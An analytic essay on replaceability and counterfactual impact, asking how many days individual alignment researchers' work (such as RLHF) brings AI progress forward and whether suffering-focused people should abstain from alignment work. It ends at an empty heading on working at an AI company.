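# Replaceability and how much individual alignment researchers speed up AI

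## What replaceability means and what is being measured

Alignment research aims to get AI systems to try to do what their designers intended. Much of it also makes the systems more useful, because they do what people ask, and useful systems attract customers, money and engineers. A researcher trying to make powerful AI safer may therefore also make it arrive sooner. People disagree about how much sooner, and much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without that researcher's work. If another team would have done the same work a month later, the researcher probably sped up AI only a little, even if the work was important.

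A person's *counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens if she acts and what would happen if she did not. Her *replaceability* is how much of her work others would have done without her, and how soon.

### The surgeon and the runner-up

Much of this vocabulary comes from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd gives the standard example in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). A surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations, but her counterfactual impact is less than 100 lives, because if she had turned the job down, the hospital would probably have hired someone else who would have saved many of the same patients.

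The example leaves open how much less. *Just what is making a difference*, an early 80,000 Hours post that the organisation now marks as out of date, argued that ethical careers attract fierce competition and that the runner-up for a competitive job is nearly as good as the winner, so most people who take such a job make a difference of "almost zero". By 2015 Todd considered this view misleadingly simple and apologised for it, since it may have put people off jobs in which they would have done a lot of good. Sometimes an employer can't find anyone else at the same salary, so the post stays empty. The person who gets the offer is also likely to be better at the job than the next in line, and the runner-up does some other job instead, which counts too. Todd made the same point about harm. Even if replacement halves the damage a person does in a very harmful job, the remaining damage is still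 large.

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) gives a fairly exact treatment of one part of replaceability, which is how many more jobs of a certain kind come to exist when one more person joins the pool of workers for them. In an ordinary labour market the answer is between zero and one, because the newcomer pushes wages down slightly, which leads employers to hire slightly more people and some workers to move to other trades. Suppose that for each dollar wages fall, employers create *d* jobs and *s* workers leave. Wages fall until the new jobs and the departures together make room for one person, so the newcomer adds *d*/(*d* + *s*) jobs, or half a job if employers and workers are equally responsive.

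Half a job is an expected value. Most employers will not react to a wage of $15.00 instead of $15.01, but a cent may change one employer's decision.

At one extreme of replaceability, a profession fixes the number of training places, as with barristers in the UK, so one more applicant adds no barristers. At the other is threshold hiring, where an employer short of suitable people takes on anyone above a certain standard, so one more qualified applicant means roughly one more employee. 80,000 Hours used the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had very particular requirements and trouble meeting them.

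In a later podcast, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd expressed the idea as a ratio: a person's actual impact divided by the impact she appears to have. If the surgeon's 100 operations leave only ten more people alive than there would otherwise have been, the ratio is 10%. A lower ratio means that a person is more replaceable, and a completely replaceable person scores zero. For the labour-market effect alone, Todd guessed an average of 0.5, a figure that his interviewer, Arden Koehler, called suspiciously convenient. Other factors can matter much more than this effect. Rich countries already have so many doctors that an extra one mostly treats less urgent cases, and the figures in 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?* imply about three lives saved over a whole career. Differences in skill can raise the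 ratio. If the best candidate would achieve twice as much as the runner-up, half of her impact remains even if the runner-up would certainly have taken her place.

Todd's example of threshold hiring, in the same conversation, was technical AI safety, where several organisations had money to spare and anyone good enough could usually get a job. That was one informed observer's impression in 2020. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024), 80,000 Hours still counted high salaries and fast hiring at the leading AI companies as signs that they were short of talent. If so, alignment researchers are hard to replace as employees, but their results may not be. A laboratory may be unable to fill a vacancy while a rival is close to the same discovery, and in a crowded field someone else is more likely to do the same thing soon afterwards, as 80,000 Hours points out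 in *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*.

The runner-up also matters more here than in the surgeon's case, at least to someone who worries about speeding AI up. Suppose a researcher turns down an alignment post for that reason, and the runner-up leaves another AI job to take it. Someone else may then leave a third AI job to fill the runner-up's old one, and so on. The field ends up one researcher smaller if the last vacancy stays empty, but the same size as before if it goes to someone who would otherwise have worked outside AI. The researcher who turned down the job can rarely find out which happened, because that requires knowing a good deal about the labour market.

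### How alignment research can bring AI forward

*Capabilities spillover* is the part of alignment research that also makes AI systems more capable, useful or profitable. The textbook section *Safety and General Capabilities* calls much the same thing "capabilities externalities" and advises researchers to prefer work that advances safety faster than it advances capabilities.

Some of the disagreement over spillover is about what "capabilities" means. A commenter in the forum thread *Alignment and capabilities* argues that if the word covers anything that makes an AI more useful to a person or a company, then alignment research is by definition capabilities research, though a very small part of it. If the word has a narrower meaning, such as the range of difficult tasks a system can perform, much alignment work adds nothing to capabilities. The claim that alignment research "is really" capabilities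 research therefore can't be assessed without a definition. For timelines, the relevant question is whether the work leads, even indirectly, to powerful AI arriving earlier.

The most direct way alignment research could speed up AI is by making products more useful. A language model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Training the same model to answer the way people want can make it useful in an office, even if its underlying knowledge stays the same. According to 80,000 Hours, the basic reason alignment research might speed up AI is that people are more likely to adopt and build on a system that does what they want.

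A company whose assistant behaves well earns revenue and attracts investors, and it can spend that money on more computing power for the next, larger model. The alignment researcher has then helped pay for that model without contributing to its design. This chain is longer, and it can break if investors would have paid anyway or if the company is short of chips rather than cash.

Spillover can also travel through the methods themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. It is widely considered an alignment technique, but a team with no interest in safety can take over the recipe and use it to improve whatever its customers will pay for. Developers have every reason to do so when a safety method also improves performance. A comment under *The case for a negative alignment tax* predicts that there are many more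 such methods to find, ones that even a purely profit-seeking company would have to adopt. (An "alignment tax" is the performance a developer gives up to make a system aligned; a negative tax is a gain.)

None of this shows that alignment research does more harm than good, even if faster AI progress is bad. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it also speeds up AI, though it acknowledges that people disagree about which research does. It doesn't estimate the size of the speedup.

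### The number of days

To put a number on it, one needs a quantity. *Marginal acceleration* is the number of days by which one person's or organisation's work brings forward a stated AI milestone, after allowing for replacement:

marginal acceleration = (date of the milestone without the person) − (date with her)

Suppose the milestone is the first AI system that can run a research laboratory without human help. If it would arrive on 4 March 2035 without a certain researcher and on 1 March 2035 with her, her marginal acceleration is three days. The number can be negative, because someone who starts a mediocre project may keep a better one from starting and so delay the milestone.

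This subtraction already accounts for replacement, because the world without her includes whoever would have taken her place. Discounting an estimate based on the dates for replaceability would therefore count replacement twice, but an estimate based on her share of the field's work does need the discount.

Nobody can observe when an AI milestone would have been reached without a particular researcher, so any figure for her marginal acceleration is the difference between two expected dates, and it depends on a model of how research labour turns into progress. The figure also depends on which milestone is chosen. Research that brings a popular chat product forward by half a year may bring forward a system that can run a laboratory by much less, if that system is limited by the supply of chips.

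In an essay on scientific careers, Carl Shulman argues that research in general should be measured by how much sooner it brings discoveries. His example is the agronomist Norman Borlaug, whose wheat varieties helped to end famine in South Asia and whom some people credit with saving a billion lives. Shulman argues that others would eventually have made the same discoveries, so Borlaug's achievement was to bring them forward by years. Most scientists can hope to speed up discoveries by much less, but that may still do a lot of good. Malaria killed 781,000 people in 2009. At that rate, eradicating it one day sooner would save 2,139 lives, and 40 seconds sooner would save one. The same arithmetic applies to harms, so bringing a harm forward by a few days may also matter a lot.

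Arguments about acceleration often confuse this quantity with a related one, especially credit. Gregor Mendel is credited with discovering the laws of inheritance, but his contemporaries neglected them and several scientists rediscovered them decades later. A commenter in *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* therefore doubts that Mendel's own work changed much. People can also speed up work without getting credit, as an assistant may by saving a researcher a tenth of her time. The fact that alignment researchers invented a famous technique is therefore weak evidence about how many days they sped up AI.

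Speeding up one system is also different from speeding up the field. If an alignment team helps its company release a model three months early, this doesn't show how much the rest of the field sped up. As 80,000 Hours notes, progress at one company can spur on its rivals, or reach them through leaks and published results, but companies also compete for the same chips, staff and investors, so one company's progress can slow another's. The effect can also change over time. If AI research slows down today while the world keeps making computer chips, researchers may later have more hardware than they know how to use (known as a hardware overhang) and catch up quickly. A month gained now might then shrink to a few days, or to nothing, by the time a later milestone arrives.

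A researcher can be replaceable in her effect on AI timelines but not in other respects. Suppose a careful researcher takes a post that a less careful one would otherwise have filled, and the two work equally fast. Her marginal acceleration is zero, but her counterfactual impact may still be large because she asks different questions, objects to different plans and perhaps sways her employer's policy.

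### Suffering and the arrival date

That last distinction matters especially to people with *suffering-focused* ethical views, who prioritise reducing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. Many of them worry about *s-risks*, which are risks of future suffering on an astronomical scale, such as a civilisation running enormous numbers of digital minds in miserable conditions. They also have reason to care about *value lock-in*, the point after which the values that govern the long-term future become very hard to change, which powerful AI could bring about soon. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the rights of digital beings and the division of resources beyond Earth among the "forks in the road" that rapid AI progress may force the world to face with little time for deliberation or trial and error.

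If lock-in follows soon after powerful AI, a later date would leave more years to persuade people that digital minds matter, or to learn how to prevent the worst outcomes. But delay might let less scrupulous developers catch up, or build up a hardware overhang that makes the eventual transition more abrupt, and it would prolong any present suffering that AI could help to end. Preferences about timing also depend on moral views. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people who already exist and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, likening superintelligence for them to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Someone whose first concern is suffering has no particular reason to weigh interests this way.

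Some people with suffering-focused views consider *abstention*, which means declining to do alignment research in order to avoid speeding up AI or helping to bring about a future they think would be bad. The first motive depends on how much their own work would speed up AI. If others would do the same work just as soon, abstaining doesn't change when AI arrives, and it leaves the alignment field with one fewer person who prioritizes suffering.

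## Whether one alignment researcher's work is negligible or adds up

A researcher considering abstaining because her work might speed up AI needs to know whether one person's contribution is big enough to matter. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, argued that it usually isn't. He was answering people who thought his RLHF work had done harm. How much RLHF sped up AI is a separate dispute, but most of his argument applies to any alignment research. He thinks people should expect by default that safety research causes only a small part of AI progress. The details of a particular case can overturn that expectation, but he thinks the people who worry about it mostly haven't engaged with those details realistically.

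### A small part of a large field

Christiano starts with the fact that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, so they account for a small fraction of its progress unless they are unusually good at speeding it up. They are probably worse at speeding it up than average, because they aren't trying to. An engineer whose job is to make models cheaper to train works on that all day, whereas an alignment researcher occasionally comes up with something commercially useful while working on something else.

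He also thinks having more people work at the same time brings diminishing returns. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the speed of a field, because some duplicate each other's work, some wait for the same computers, and some can't start until a colleague has finished an earlier step. If so, losing one researcher slows a crowded field by less than her proportional share.

His remaining premise is that as a method becomes more valuable commercially, it becomes more *overdetermined* that someone will develop it, meaning that it would happen even without any particular person working on it. Suppose an alignment researcher invents a training method in 2018, when no product depends on it and nobody else is working on it. At first it speeds up AI very little, because nobody makes money from it. By 2023 it may be worth billions, but on this view many companies have a reason to look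 for it by then, and one of them would have found it anyway. Christiano described his own work this way in the comments under his post, saying that his team did it before it was a big deal commercially, and that otherwise other people would have done it later, when it mattered.

This argument only works if someone else would have thought of the method by about the time it becomes valuable. If it becomes valuable in 2020 and nobody else would have thought of it until 2023, the researcher has given the industry three extra years of using it. That speeds up AI by much less than three years, since one method is only part of AI progress, but the effect may not be negligible.

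The headcount also depends on which researchers one counts. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that most machine learning researchers are making local progress on narrower problems rather than trying to build general AI, and that capabilities progress is much easier than alignment progress. Christiano replied to the second point by saying that what matters is how much alignment researchers speed up AI relative to capabilities researchers, and that if capabilities progress is easy, it is easy for both groups.

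That seems right, but it doesn't answer the first point. Suppose there are 30,000 machine learning researchers and 300 of them, or 1%, work on safety. If only 3,000 of the 30,000 do anything that brings powerful AI closer, and all 300 safety researchers are among them, safety researchers make up 10% of that group. They might still contribute less than 10% of the speed, for the other reasons Christiano gives, but the estimate starts at 10% instead of 1%.

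The history of language models gives his view some support, since at least two of the main steps towards today's models came from people who were not doing alignment research. The same commenter believed that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, had begun as an alignment strategy, just as RLHF had, which would suggest that safety researchers had played an outsized role. Christiano answered that language researchers at Google had introduced the transformer, the design on which GPT is built, that Alec Radford at OpenAI had introduced the method for training it, and that neither had any connection to alignment. A participant who had thought otherwise looked into it and agreed.

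### Whether the path of technology is fixed

Christiano's claim is about the size of one group's contribution. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a much broader claim, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now. The three previously worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, and now run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all jobs. They therefore have a commercial interest in their conclusion, though this doesn't make it false.

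They argue that inventions form a tree, in which each depends on earlier ones, and that people discover this tree rather than design it. Nobody can build a telescope before someone has learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, someone soon takes the next step, and often several people do. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Isolated societies also arrive at similar solutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Cortés reached Mexico, yet both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies.

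Barnett and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. They infer from Nvidia's chip revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Two years is a very short gap in the history of technology, but a long one for someone who measures marginal acceleration in days. The example doesn't show how much of that gap depended on particular people.

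One objection is that societies sometimes reject a technology. Barnett and colleagues reply that this happens when there is a good substitute. The United States could do without much nuclear power because it had coal and gas, but many countries built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. When the US government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, the attempt collapsed within five years. They concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but argue that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint is weak evidence against their theory. They may be right, but this makes the theory hard to test, because whenever people have given up a technology, one can say afterwards that the substitutes were good or the benefits were slow to arrive.

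Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers can delay a technology, and deny only that they can prevent it. For one researcher's effect on timelines, this concession matters more than any of these examples. It could be certain that someone will build powerful AI but uncertain whether they will do so in 2032 or 2035. The essay describes the one real choice as whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it, and ends by inviting software engineers to help accelerate it. If a start-up's engineers can bring the date forward, an alignment researcher's work could affect it too.

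The essay's critics mostly attack a different part of it. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism and argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that the argument leaves out how large-scale agency might change. He grants that humanity isn't very coordinated now, but he sees a trend towards more deliberate choice and thinks a civilisation that acted intentionally could choose its path through the tree. Both objections are about what many people could do together. They may well be right, but a researcher who quietly turns down a job hasn't coordinated anyone, so neither objection shows that her own effect on the date is large.

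### Whether someone else would have noticed

The fullest statement of the opposite view is *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture that replies to Christiano by name. It starts from the premise that anyone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10% should regard speeding up AI as obviously bad. It accepts that some circumstances might require doing so, but says the case would have to be overwhelming.

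The post then disputes the idea that someone would have developed any useful method anyway. Valuable methods always attract people to develop them only if the market is efficient, and markets only come close to efficiency when many well-informed people compete hard. Machine learning had few researchers at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure. The post allows that RLHF or something like it might have come along eventually, but argues that a researcher shouldn't assume an idea is obvious to everyone because it is obvious to her.

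The post's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before answering. For a few years, hardly anyone knew of this trick outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model. Once it spread, AI companies began training their models to reason this way, and the models improved significantly. This is fairly good evidence against the assumption that someone will pick up a useful idea within weeks, especially since anyone with access to a language model could have tried it. The post also says that the delay drastically slowed progress. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind asked why anyone should believe this, and the example alone isn't enough to show it.

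The argument has probably also become weaker since 2023, by its own logic. If good ideas went unused because of a lack of competition, the money and people that have entered AI since ChatGPT should have shortened the delay. An alignment researcher who publishes a useful trick now is probably easier to replace than one who did so in 2019.

### Early gains on a rising curve

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that even if others would have done the work only a little later, this small head start may eventually lose the world a great deal of time. Progress in a research direction often follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until the direction runs out and the curve flattens. A graph in the post shows two curves that start slightly apart, and the higher one reaches the level of a lethal AI much sooner.

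The DeepMind commenter replied that the "small" push in the graph was enormous, equal to all the progress the field would otherwise make in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. To have such an effect, a researcher might have to get GPT-3's performance out of the computing power used for GPT-2. The commenter also argued that there is nothing to gain by thinking about compounding on an exponential curve, and that a milestone arrives earlier by the time the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress.

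This is easy to check. Let capability double every *D* days, and suppose a discovery multiplies it by 1 + *g*. If growth then continues at the same rate, every later milestone arrives earlier by

*D* × log₂(1 + *g*) days.

Under the formula, the time saved doesn't depend on when the discovery is made or how far away the milestone is. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that raises it by 1% brings every later milestone forward by about five days, whether the milestone is two years away or twenty. A discovery would have to double capability to bring them forward by a whole year.

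One of the post's writers answered that the graph was only meant to show that effects compound. In the writer's example, a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment in AI, and that investment grows by 20% a year. After ten years the extra amount is far more than $2 billion.

Suppose investment starts at $100 billion and grows 20% a year, and a discovery adds $2 billion at the start. That $2 billion does grow to about $12.4 billion in ten years, but all the other investment grows at the same rate. The total after ten years is $619 billion without the discovery and $632 billion with it. The gap in dollars has grown sixfold, but the discovery still adds only 2%, which is worth about 40 days of growth, the same as at the start.

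Early gains matter more under some assumptions. One is that a discovery adds a fixed amount of capability rather than multiplying what is already there. If capability stands at 100 units and doubles every year, one extra unit now is worth about five days of progress. Three years later, with capability at 800, the same extra unit is worth about 16 hours. The DeepMind commenter asked why a discovery should have the same value now as later. That is a fair question, because many advances look more like multipliers. A more efficient training method, for example, gets more out of whatever hardware a company has.

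Growth might also be faster than exponential. Another participant in the discussion agreed that the exponential model didn't support the post's conclusion, but suggested that a hyperbolic one might, and thought someone should work this out. In the simplest hyperbolic model, the rate of progress is proportional to the square of capability, and capability grows without limit as a finite date approaches. A discovery that raises capability by 1% then cuts the time left until that date by about 1%, which is 36 days if the date is ten years away and less than four days if it is one year away. Something like this could happen if better AI systems keep speeding up AI research. The argument from early gains could therefore work, but it depends on growth of a particular kind, and the post offers no evidence that AI progress has that shape. Its writer said in the comments that nobody had a detailed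 enough model of progress to settle such questions.

The S-curve that the post started from weakens its argument in one respect. If the current research direction runs out before anyone reaches powerful AI, both curves end up on the same plateau until someone finds a new idea, and some or all of the head start disappears in the meantime. Christiano also expects that slowing AI now would lead to faster progress later, which would shrink the difference further.

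### Small effects that still count

None of this makes one person's effect zero, and some people think it doesn't need to be large to matter. In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, Rob Bensinger sets out the views of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Soares would like the whole world to take a break from work that might bring general AI closer. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he thinks any researcher who declines to shorten timelines still helps by leaving them longer than they would otherwise be, even if nobody else follows.

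Suppose a researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a discovery that brings powerful AI forward by three years, after allowing for replacement. She will almost certainly make no difference to when it arrives, but her expected marginal acceleration is about a day. If a day's acceleration matters to the whole world, then her expected effect matters too.

Soares values time because he thinks the bottleneck in alignment is serial work, where each step has to wait for the one before, so adding people doesn't help much. If a theoretical problem takes ten years however many people work on it, and powerful AI is eleven years off, then bringing AI forward by two years means that nobody solves the problem in time. This is true even if the work that sped things up also helped with a hundred other alignment problems. People who think alignment mostly consists of experiments that many teams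 can run at once have less reason to mind losing a few days.

His argument is aimed mainly at capabilities work at the leading AI companies, and he doesn't conclude that alignment researchers should stop their work. He also suggests doing the work without publishing the results, which is less drastic than giving it up. Unpublished ideas can leak, so this still brings AI forward in expectation, but possibly by much less. An alignment researcher worried about spillover could do the same, though her work would then be less useful to other alignment researchers.

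Counting every small effect is a problem because there are so many. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* complains that people can present almost anything as speeding up AI, directly or indirectly, and that this is paralysing the alignment community. The essay argues that slowing AI down was supposed to be a means of making it go well, but is becoming an end in itself.

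If a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing harm counts, so does a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving an important part of alignment. A researcher who adds up her small harms therefore has to add up her small benefits too. Nor can she dismiss the harms on the grounds that a single researcher rarely makes any difference, because that would dismiss the benefits as well. She needs to know the ratio between them, which she can't work out just from knowing that both are small.

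### Doing things sooner

A commenter tried to use replaceability to argue that Christiano's work on RLHF wasn't worth doing. The commenter reasoned that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had no effect, good or bad, and if they wouldn't have, he is responsible for the capabilities spillover and the work did net harm.

Christiano rejected both halves of the commenter's argument. If nobody else would have done the work, its harm still has to be weighed against its benefits, and most things have some negative effects. If others would have done it later, he did it sooner and differently, and he considers "doing things sooner" the main kind of effect anything has in most of science and engineering. He pointed out that by the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would also have no effect on the arrival of general AI, since people would have done it anyway for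 other reasons.

This seems to be the right answer, and it fits with Shulman's measurement of scientific achievement in days. But it is a problem for anyone who uses replaceability to excuse capabilities spillover. If a few months' head start makes alignment research worth doing, then a few months' head start for capabilities isn't negligible either. Anyone who discounts the harm because others would soon have done the same work has to discount the benefit somewhat too.

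Replaceability may discount a researcher's effect on alignment and their effect on capabilities by different amounts, and Christiano's defence of early RLHF work depends on this. He argued that doing RLHF early was valuable because it let researchers start on the next problem sooner. Companies would have adopted the method at about the time it became profitable, whoever had invented it. On this account, early alignment work speeds up alignment by several years and capabilities by much less.

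The argument is good when the next problem is ready to work on. Christiano admitted that this was doubtful in his own case. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF didn't work well with models the size of GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later, so he could have let others develop the method and spent his time on something else. He called this the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact. It reduces the benefit without adding to the harm, and a researcher deciding whether to start early on another method could also ask whether the research meant to build on it would work yet.

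### Talent, money and rivals

The headcount argument assumes that an alignment researcher is an average member of the field, which may be wrong because talent is scarce and people who can get a job on an alignment team can often train large models too. Christiano concedes part of this. He thinks the main argument that the safety community has done harm is that people who cared about safety helped train language models, and that RLHF has little to do with it. If he is right, looking for spillover in alignment papers will miss much of the effect. It would be more useful to ask what else alignment researchers do at their companies, and who would do it if they left.

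A successful product can draw in rivals as well as money. One of Christiano's critics argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Besides the shorter timelines, he worried most about the number of companies entering the field. He thought two very large corporations would be less careful than the AI labs that had led until then, and that regulation would be harder to pass once both had committed themselves. Christiano estimated a smaller effect on timelines, but agreed that this effect was probably less important than the entry of more people.

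How much of these effects to attribute to an alignment researcher depends on what would have happened otherwise. According to Christiano, ChatGPT had such an impact because language models were already much better than most people realised, and something would soon have closed that gap, probably the release of GPT-4 if nothing else did. On this view, a popular product mostly affects when investors find out what the technology can do, and they would have found out soon anyway. Another commenter doubted that the arrival of large companies is bad for regulation. Big companies often like rules that they can afford and their smaller competitors can't, and a series of startling products may make the public keener on regulating AI. Together these replies make it harder to say how much difference an early product makes, though neither shows that drawing in money and rivals is harmless.

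*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that investment, publications and prestige all reward capabilities work, so people will find reasons to believe it's harmless faster than reasons to believe it's harmful. And since any group can go ahead without asking the others, the field will do more of this work than is ideal. Both are reasons to distrust a researcher who says that her own work has a negligible effect on the speed of AI progress.

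The DeepMind commenter disagreed with this description. The incentives he listed for alignment researchers mostly pointed the other way: discomfort at the thought of contributing to a catastrophe, status among friends who approve of safety work, a preference for mathematical or philosophical puzzles over engineering, and a wish to do something meaningful. He added that "others would do it soon anyway" isn't an argument for advancing capabilities. It can only show that the harm is small, which doesn't justify work that has no benefits. The incentives probably vary a lot between employers. They only affect how much to trust people's estimates, and a low estimate may still be correct even if the person making it had a motive to reach it.

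### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how soon others would do the same work. Christiano attributed his differences with his main critic to temperament as much as evidence. He tends to think that fundamentals drive technology, while his critic sees events as more contingent and random. The critic said he would be more impressed if RLHF teams had appeared at organisations with no link to Christiano or his colleagues. Independent teams are better evidence of replaceability than teams that share staff, but once a method is published, anyone who takes it up may have read about it. The best evidence therefore comes from cases where several groups were working on the same thing before any of them had announced it.

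People who agree on how replaceable a researcher is can still disagree about how much research effort speeds up AI. Suppose nobody would have replaced a certain researcher for two years. Her absence may hardly delay the field if progress depends mainly on the supply of chips, but it may delay it by months if progress depends on a few rare ideas and she had one of them. The delay also depends on the shape of the growth curve. Both sides have argued about this largely in words, and the DeepMind commenter was right to ask for equations with numbers in them.

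The two sides also count contributions differently. Christiano objected that his critic's way of assigning causes would give effects adding up to far more than the total. If ChatGPT, the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders and the surprising success of transformers each explain a large part of the variation in AI investment, the parts soon add up to many times 100%. A commenter answered that counterfactual impacts often add up to more than the total, and that this is not a mistake. If two people found a company and neither would have done it without the other, each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole company, so the sum is twice what they achieved.

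Christiano then corrected his accounting in his critic's favour. The causes' shares of the variance, which is the square of the typical variation, must add up to 100%, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². This makes a long list of causes with large effects less implausible than it looks.

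Replacement produces the opposite error. Suppose two alignment teams are each about to publish the same useful method, and nobody else is close. If either team stops, the other publishes and nothing changes, so each has a marginal acceleration of zero. If both stop, the method may not appear for years. Diminishing returns have a similar effect, because a crowded field loses little when the first few researchers leave and much more when the last few do. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* is right in this sense to warn that if every alignment researcher reasoned as Christiano does, their accelerations would add up. Each researcher could be correct that her own effect is negligible even though the group has moved the date by months.

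Whether the individual or the joint effect matters more depends partly on who is deciding. A funder who could close a whole research programme, or a community deciding what to expect of its members, should look at the joint effect. A researcher whose choice won't influence anyone else's has more reason to look at her individual effect, unless she thinks that how the others reason makes her partly responsible for the joint effect.

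## Suffering-focused reasons to abstain from alignment work or to join it

An alignment researcher's work produces the same capabilities spillover whether or not she holds suffering-focused views. But if she does, she may disagree with her colleagues about whether it is bad for powerful AI to arrive sooner and whether successful alignment would be good. Brian Tomasik wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that he had found no detailed analysis of how people who care most about preventing suffering should approach powerful AI. His own analysis, most of it about a decade old, is still one of the fullest.

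### More time to think

Tomasik argues in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) that faster technology is probably harmful on balance, though with many exceptions. The paper comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks. Teams racing to build AI have to build whatever wins, even if it falls well short of what they would like, and they have no time to bargain with others. With more time, they could add safeguards, for example against scientific simulations that contain many sentient creatures. He therefore expects more reflection to help many value systems at once.

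Tomasik asks readers to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so fast that they came close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have missed centuries of accumulated wisdom. Faster growth may well bring wisdom sooner, but he cares about how much wisdom the world has when it reaches a given level of technology.

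He also gives reasons to doubt this. Conditions may be unusually good now, and waiting could mean building AI during another Cold War. Growth may make countries more cooperative, since there is more to share. Shulman pointed out to him that AI progress may be only loosely tied to economic growth, so AI might arrive sooner if slower growth led to wars and arms races.

Extra time also helps people whose aims suffering reducers oppose. Tomasik gives the example of shelters that would let civilisation recover from near-extinction. He probably opposes them, because a recovered civilisation may colonise space and spread suffering there. If ten people favour the shelters and one opposes them, and better education multiplies both groups by a hundred, the margin in favour grows from 9 to 900. Extra years before powerful AI could have the same effect, though Tomasik hopes such cases are rare.

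Tomasik's warning about selective slowing is a bigger problem for abstention. Thoughtful people are less likely to win the race if they slow down while everyone else keeps the same pace. Tomasik was writing about whole societies, and he thought it would matter fairly little if the United States slowed down and China didn't. But a researcher who abstains on her own is slowing down selectively, because the capabilities teams carry on while the alignment field loses someone who worries about digital minds.

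In his longer essay on AI, Tomasik still thinks slower progress is probably good on balance. But he advises against trying to slow AI developers down, at least in the short term, because he regards them as the allies suffering reducers need most. He would rather avoid provoking an arms race, which he guesses could multiply funding for unsafe AI research by 10 or even 100. One alignment researcher's contribution to unsafe AI is tiny by comparison. Tomasik thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did mathematical theory partly to avoid speeding up unsafe AI. He thought this precaution mattered somewhat, but probably not much, for such a small group.

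At the time, his median estimate was that human-level AI was about 90 years away. Progress since then makes that look far too long. He allowed five to ten years just for deciding whether suffering reducers should want AI under human control. If reflection has diminishing returns, an extra month of it is worth more now than it would be if human-level AI were 90 years away.

### Whether human control reduces suffering

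Someone might also abstain because she thinks successful alignment would make the future worse. Tomasik calls an AI "controlled" if any group of humans controls it. He prefers this word to "aligned" partly because it includes AI controlled by evil people.

An uncontrolled AI that killed all biological life would end the suffering of people and animals, so it might seem better from a suffering-focused point of view. Tomasik thinks this is too quick. Such an AI might create enormous numbers of digital minds to work for it or to experiment on, and it would probably have less empathy than humans do. But humans might create many suffering minds as well, sometimes for entertainment. He compares the two futures with scores that he openly makes up, in arbitrary units:

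| Source of suffering | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Digital workers and subprograms | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that humans would find crazy | −10 | |
| Simulations people want for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
| Wild nature, preserved or simulated | | −3.2 |
| Chance of making the physical universe bigger | −100 | −70 |
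| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

Human-inspired AI has a slightly worse total. Yet Tomasik writes elsewhere in the essay that a first guess may favour it, and that controlled AI currently seems more likely to be good than bad. The scores are too rough to settle this, and he says the error bars are huge. Changing the score for simulations that people want from −100 to −80 would reverse the order. If the uncontrolled AI instead aims to minimise something, Tomasik would change its score for the size of the universe from −100 to about +50, which brings its total to −60 and puts it far ahead.

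Partly successful alignment may be worse than either failure or full success. For example, an AI's designers might want it to create many happy simulated humans, but the AI might save computing power by simulating them in too little detail, leaving them with mental disorders. An AI whose only goal is paperclips would almost certainly not make this mistake, and people who had kept control of their AI would notice it and fix it. Tomasik therefore thinks the risk may be highest when alignment is good enough to get the AI's goals close to human values but not good enough to keep humans in control. If he is right, alignment research first raises this risk and later lowers it, and nobody knows which stage the field has reached.

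*The moral blind spot in AI governance* raises the different worry that aligning AI with society's current values could preserve or even lock in its moral blind spots. This is a good reason to try to improve those values, but it doesn't show that an uncontrolled AI would cause less suffering.

### Working at an AI company

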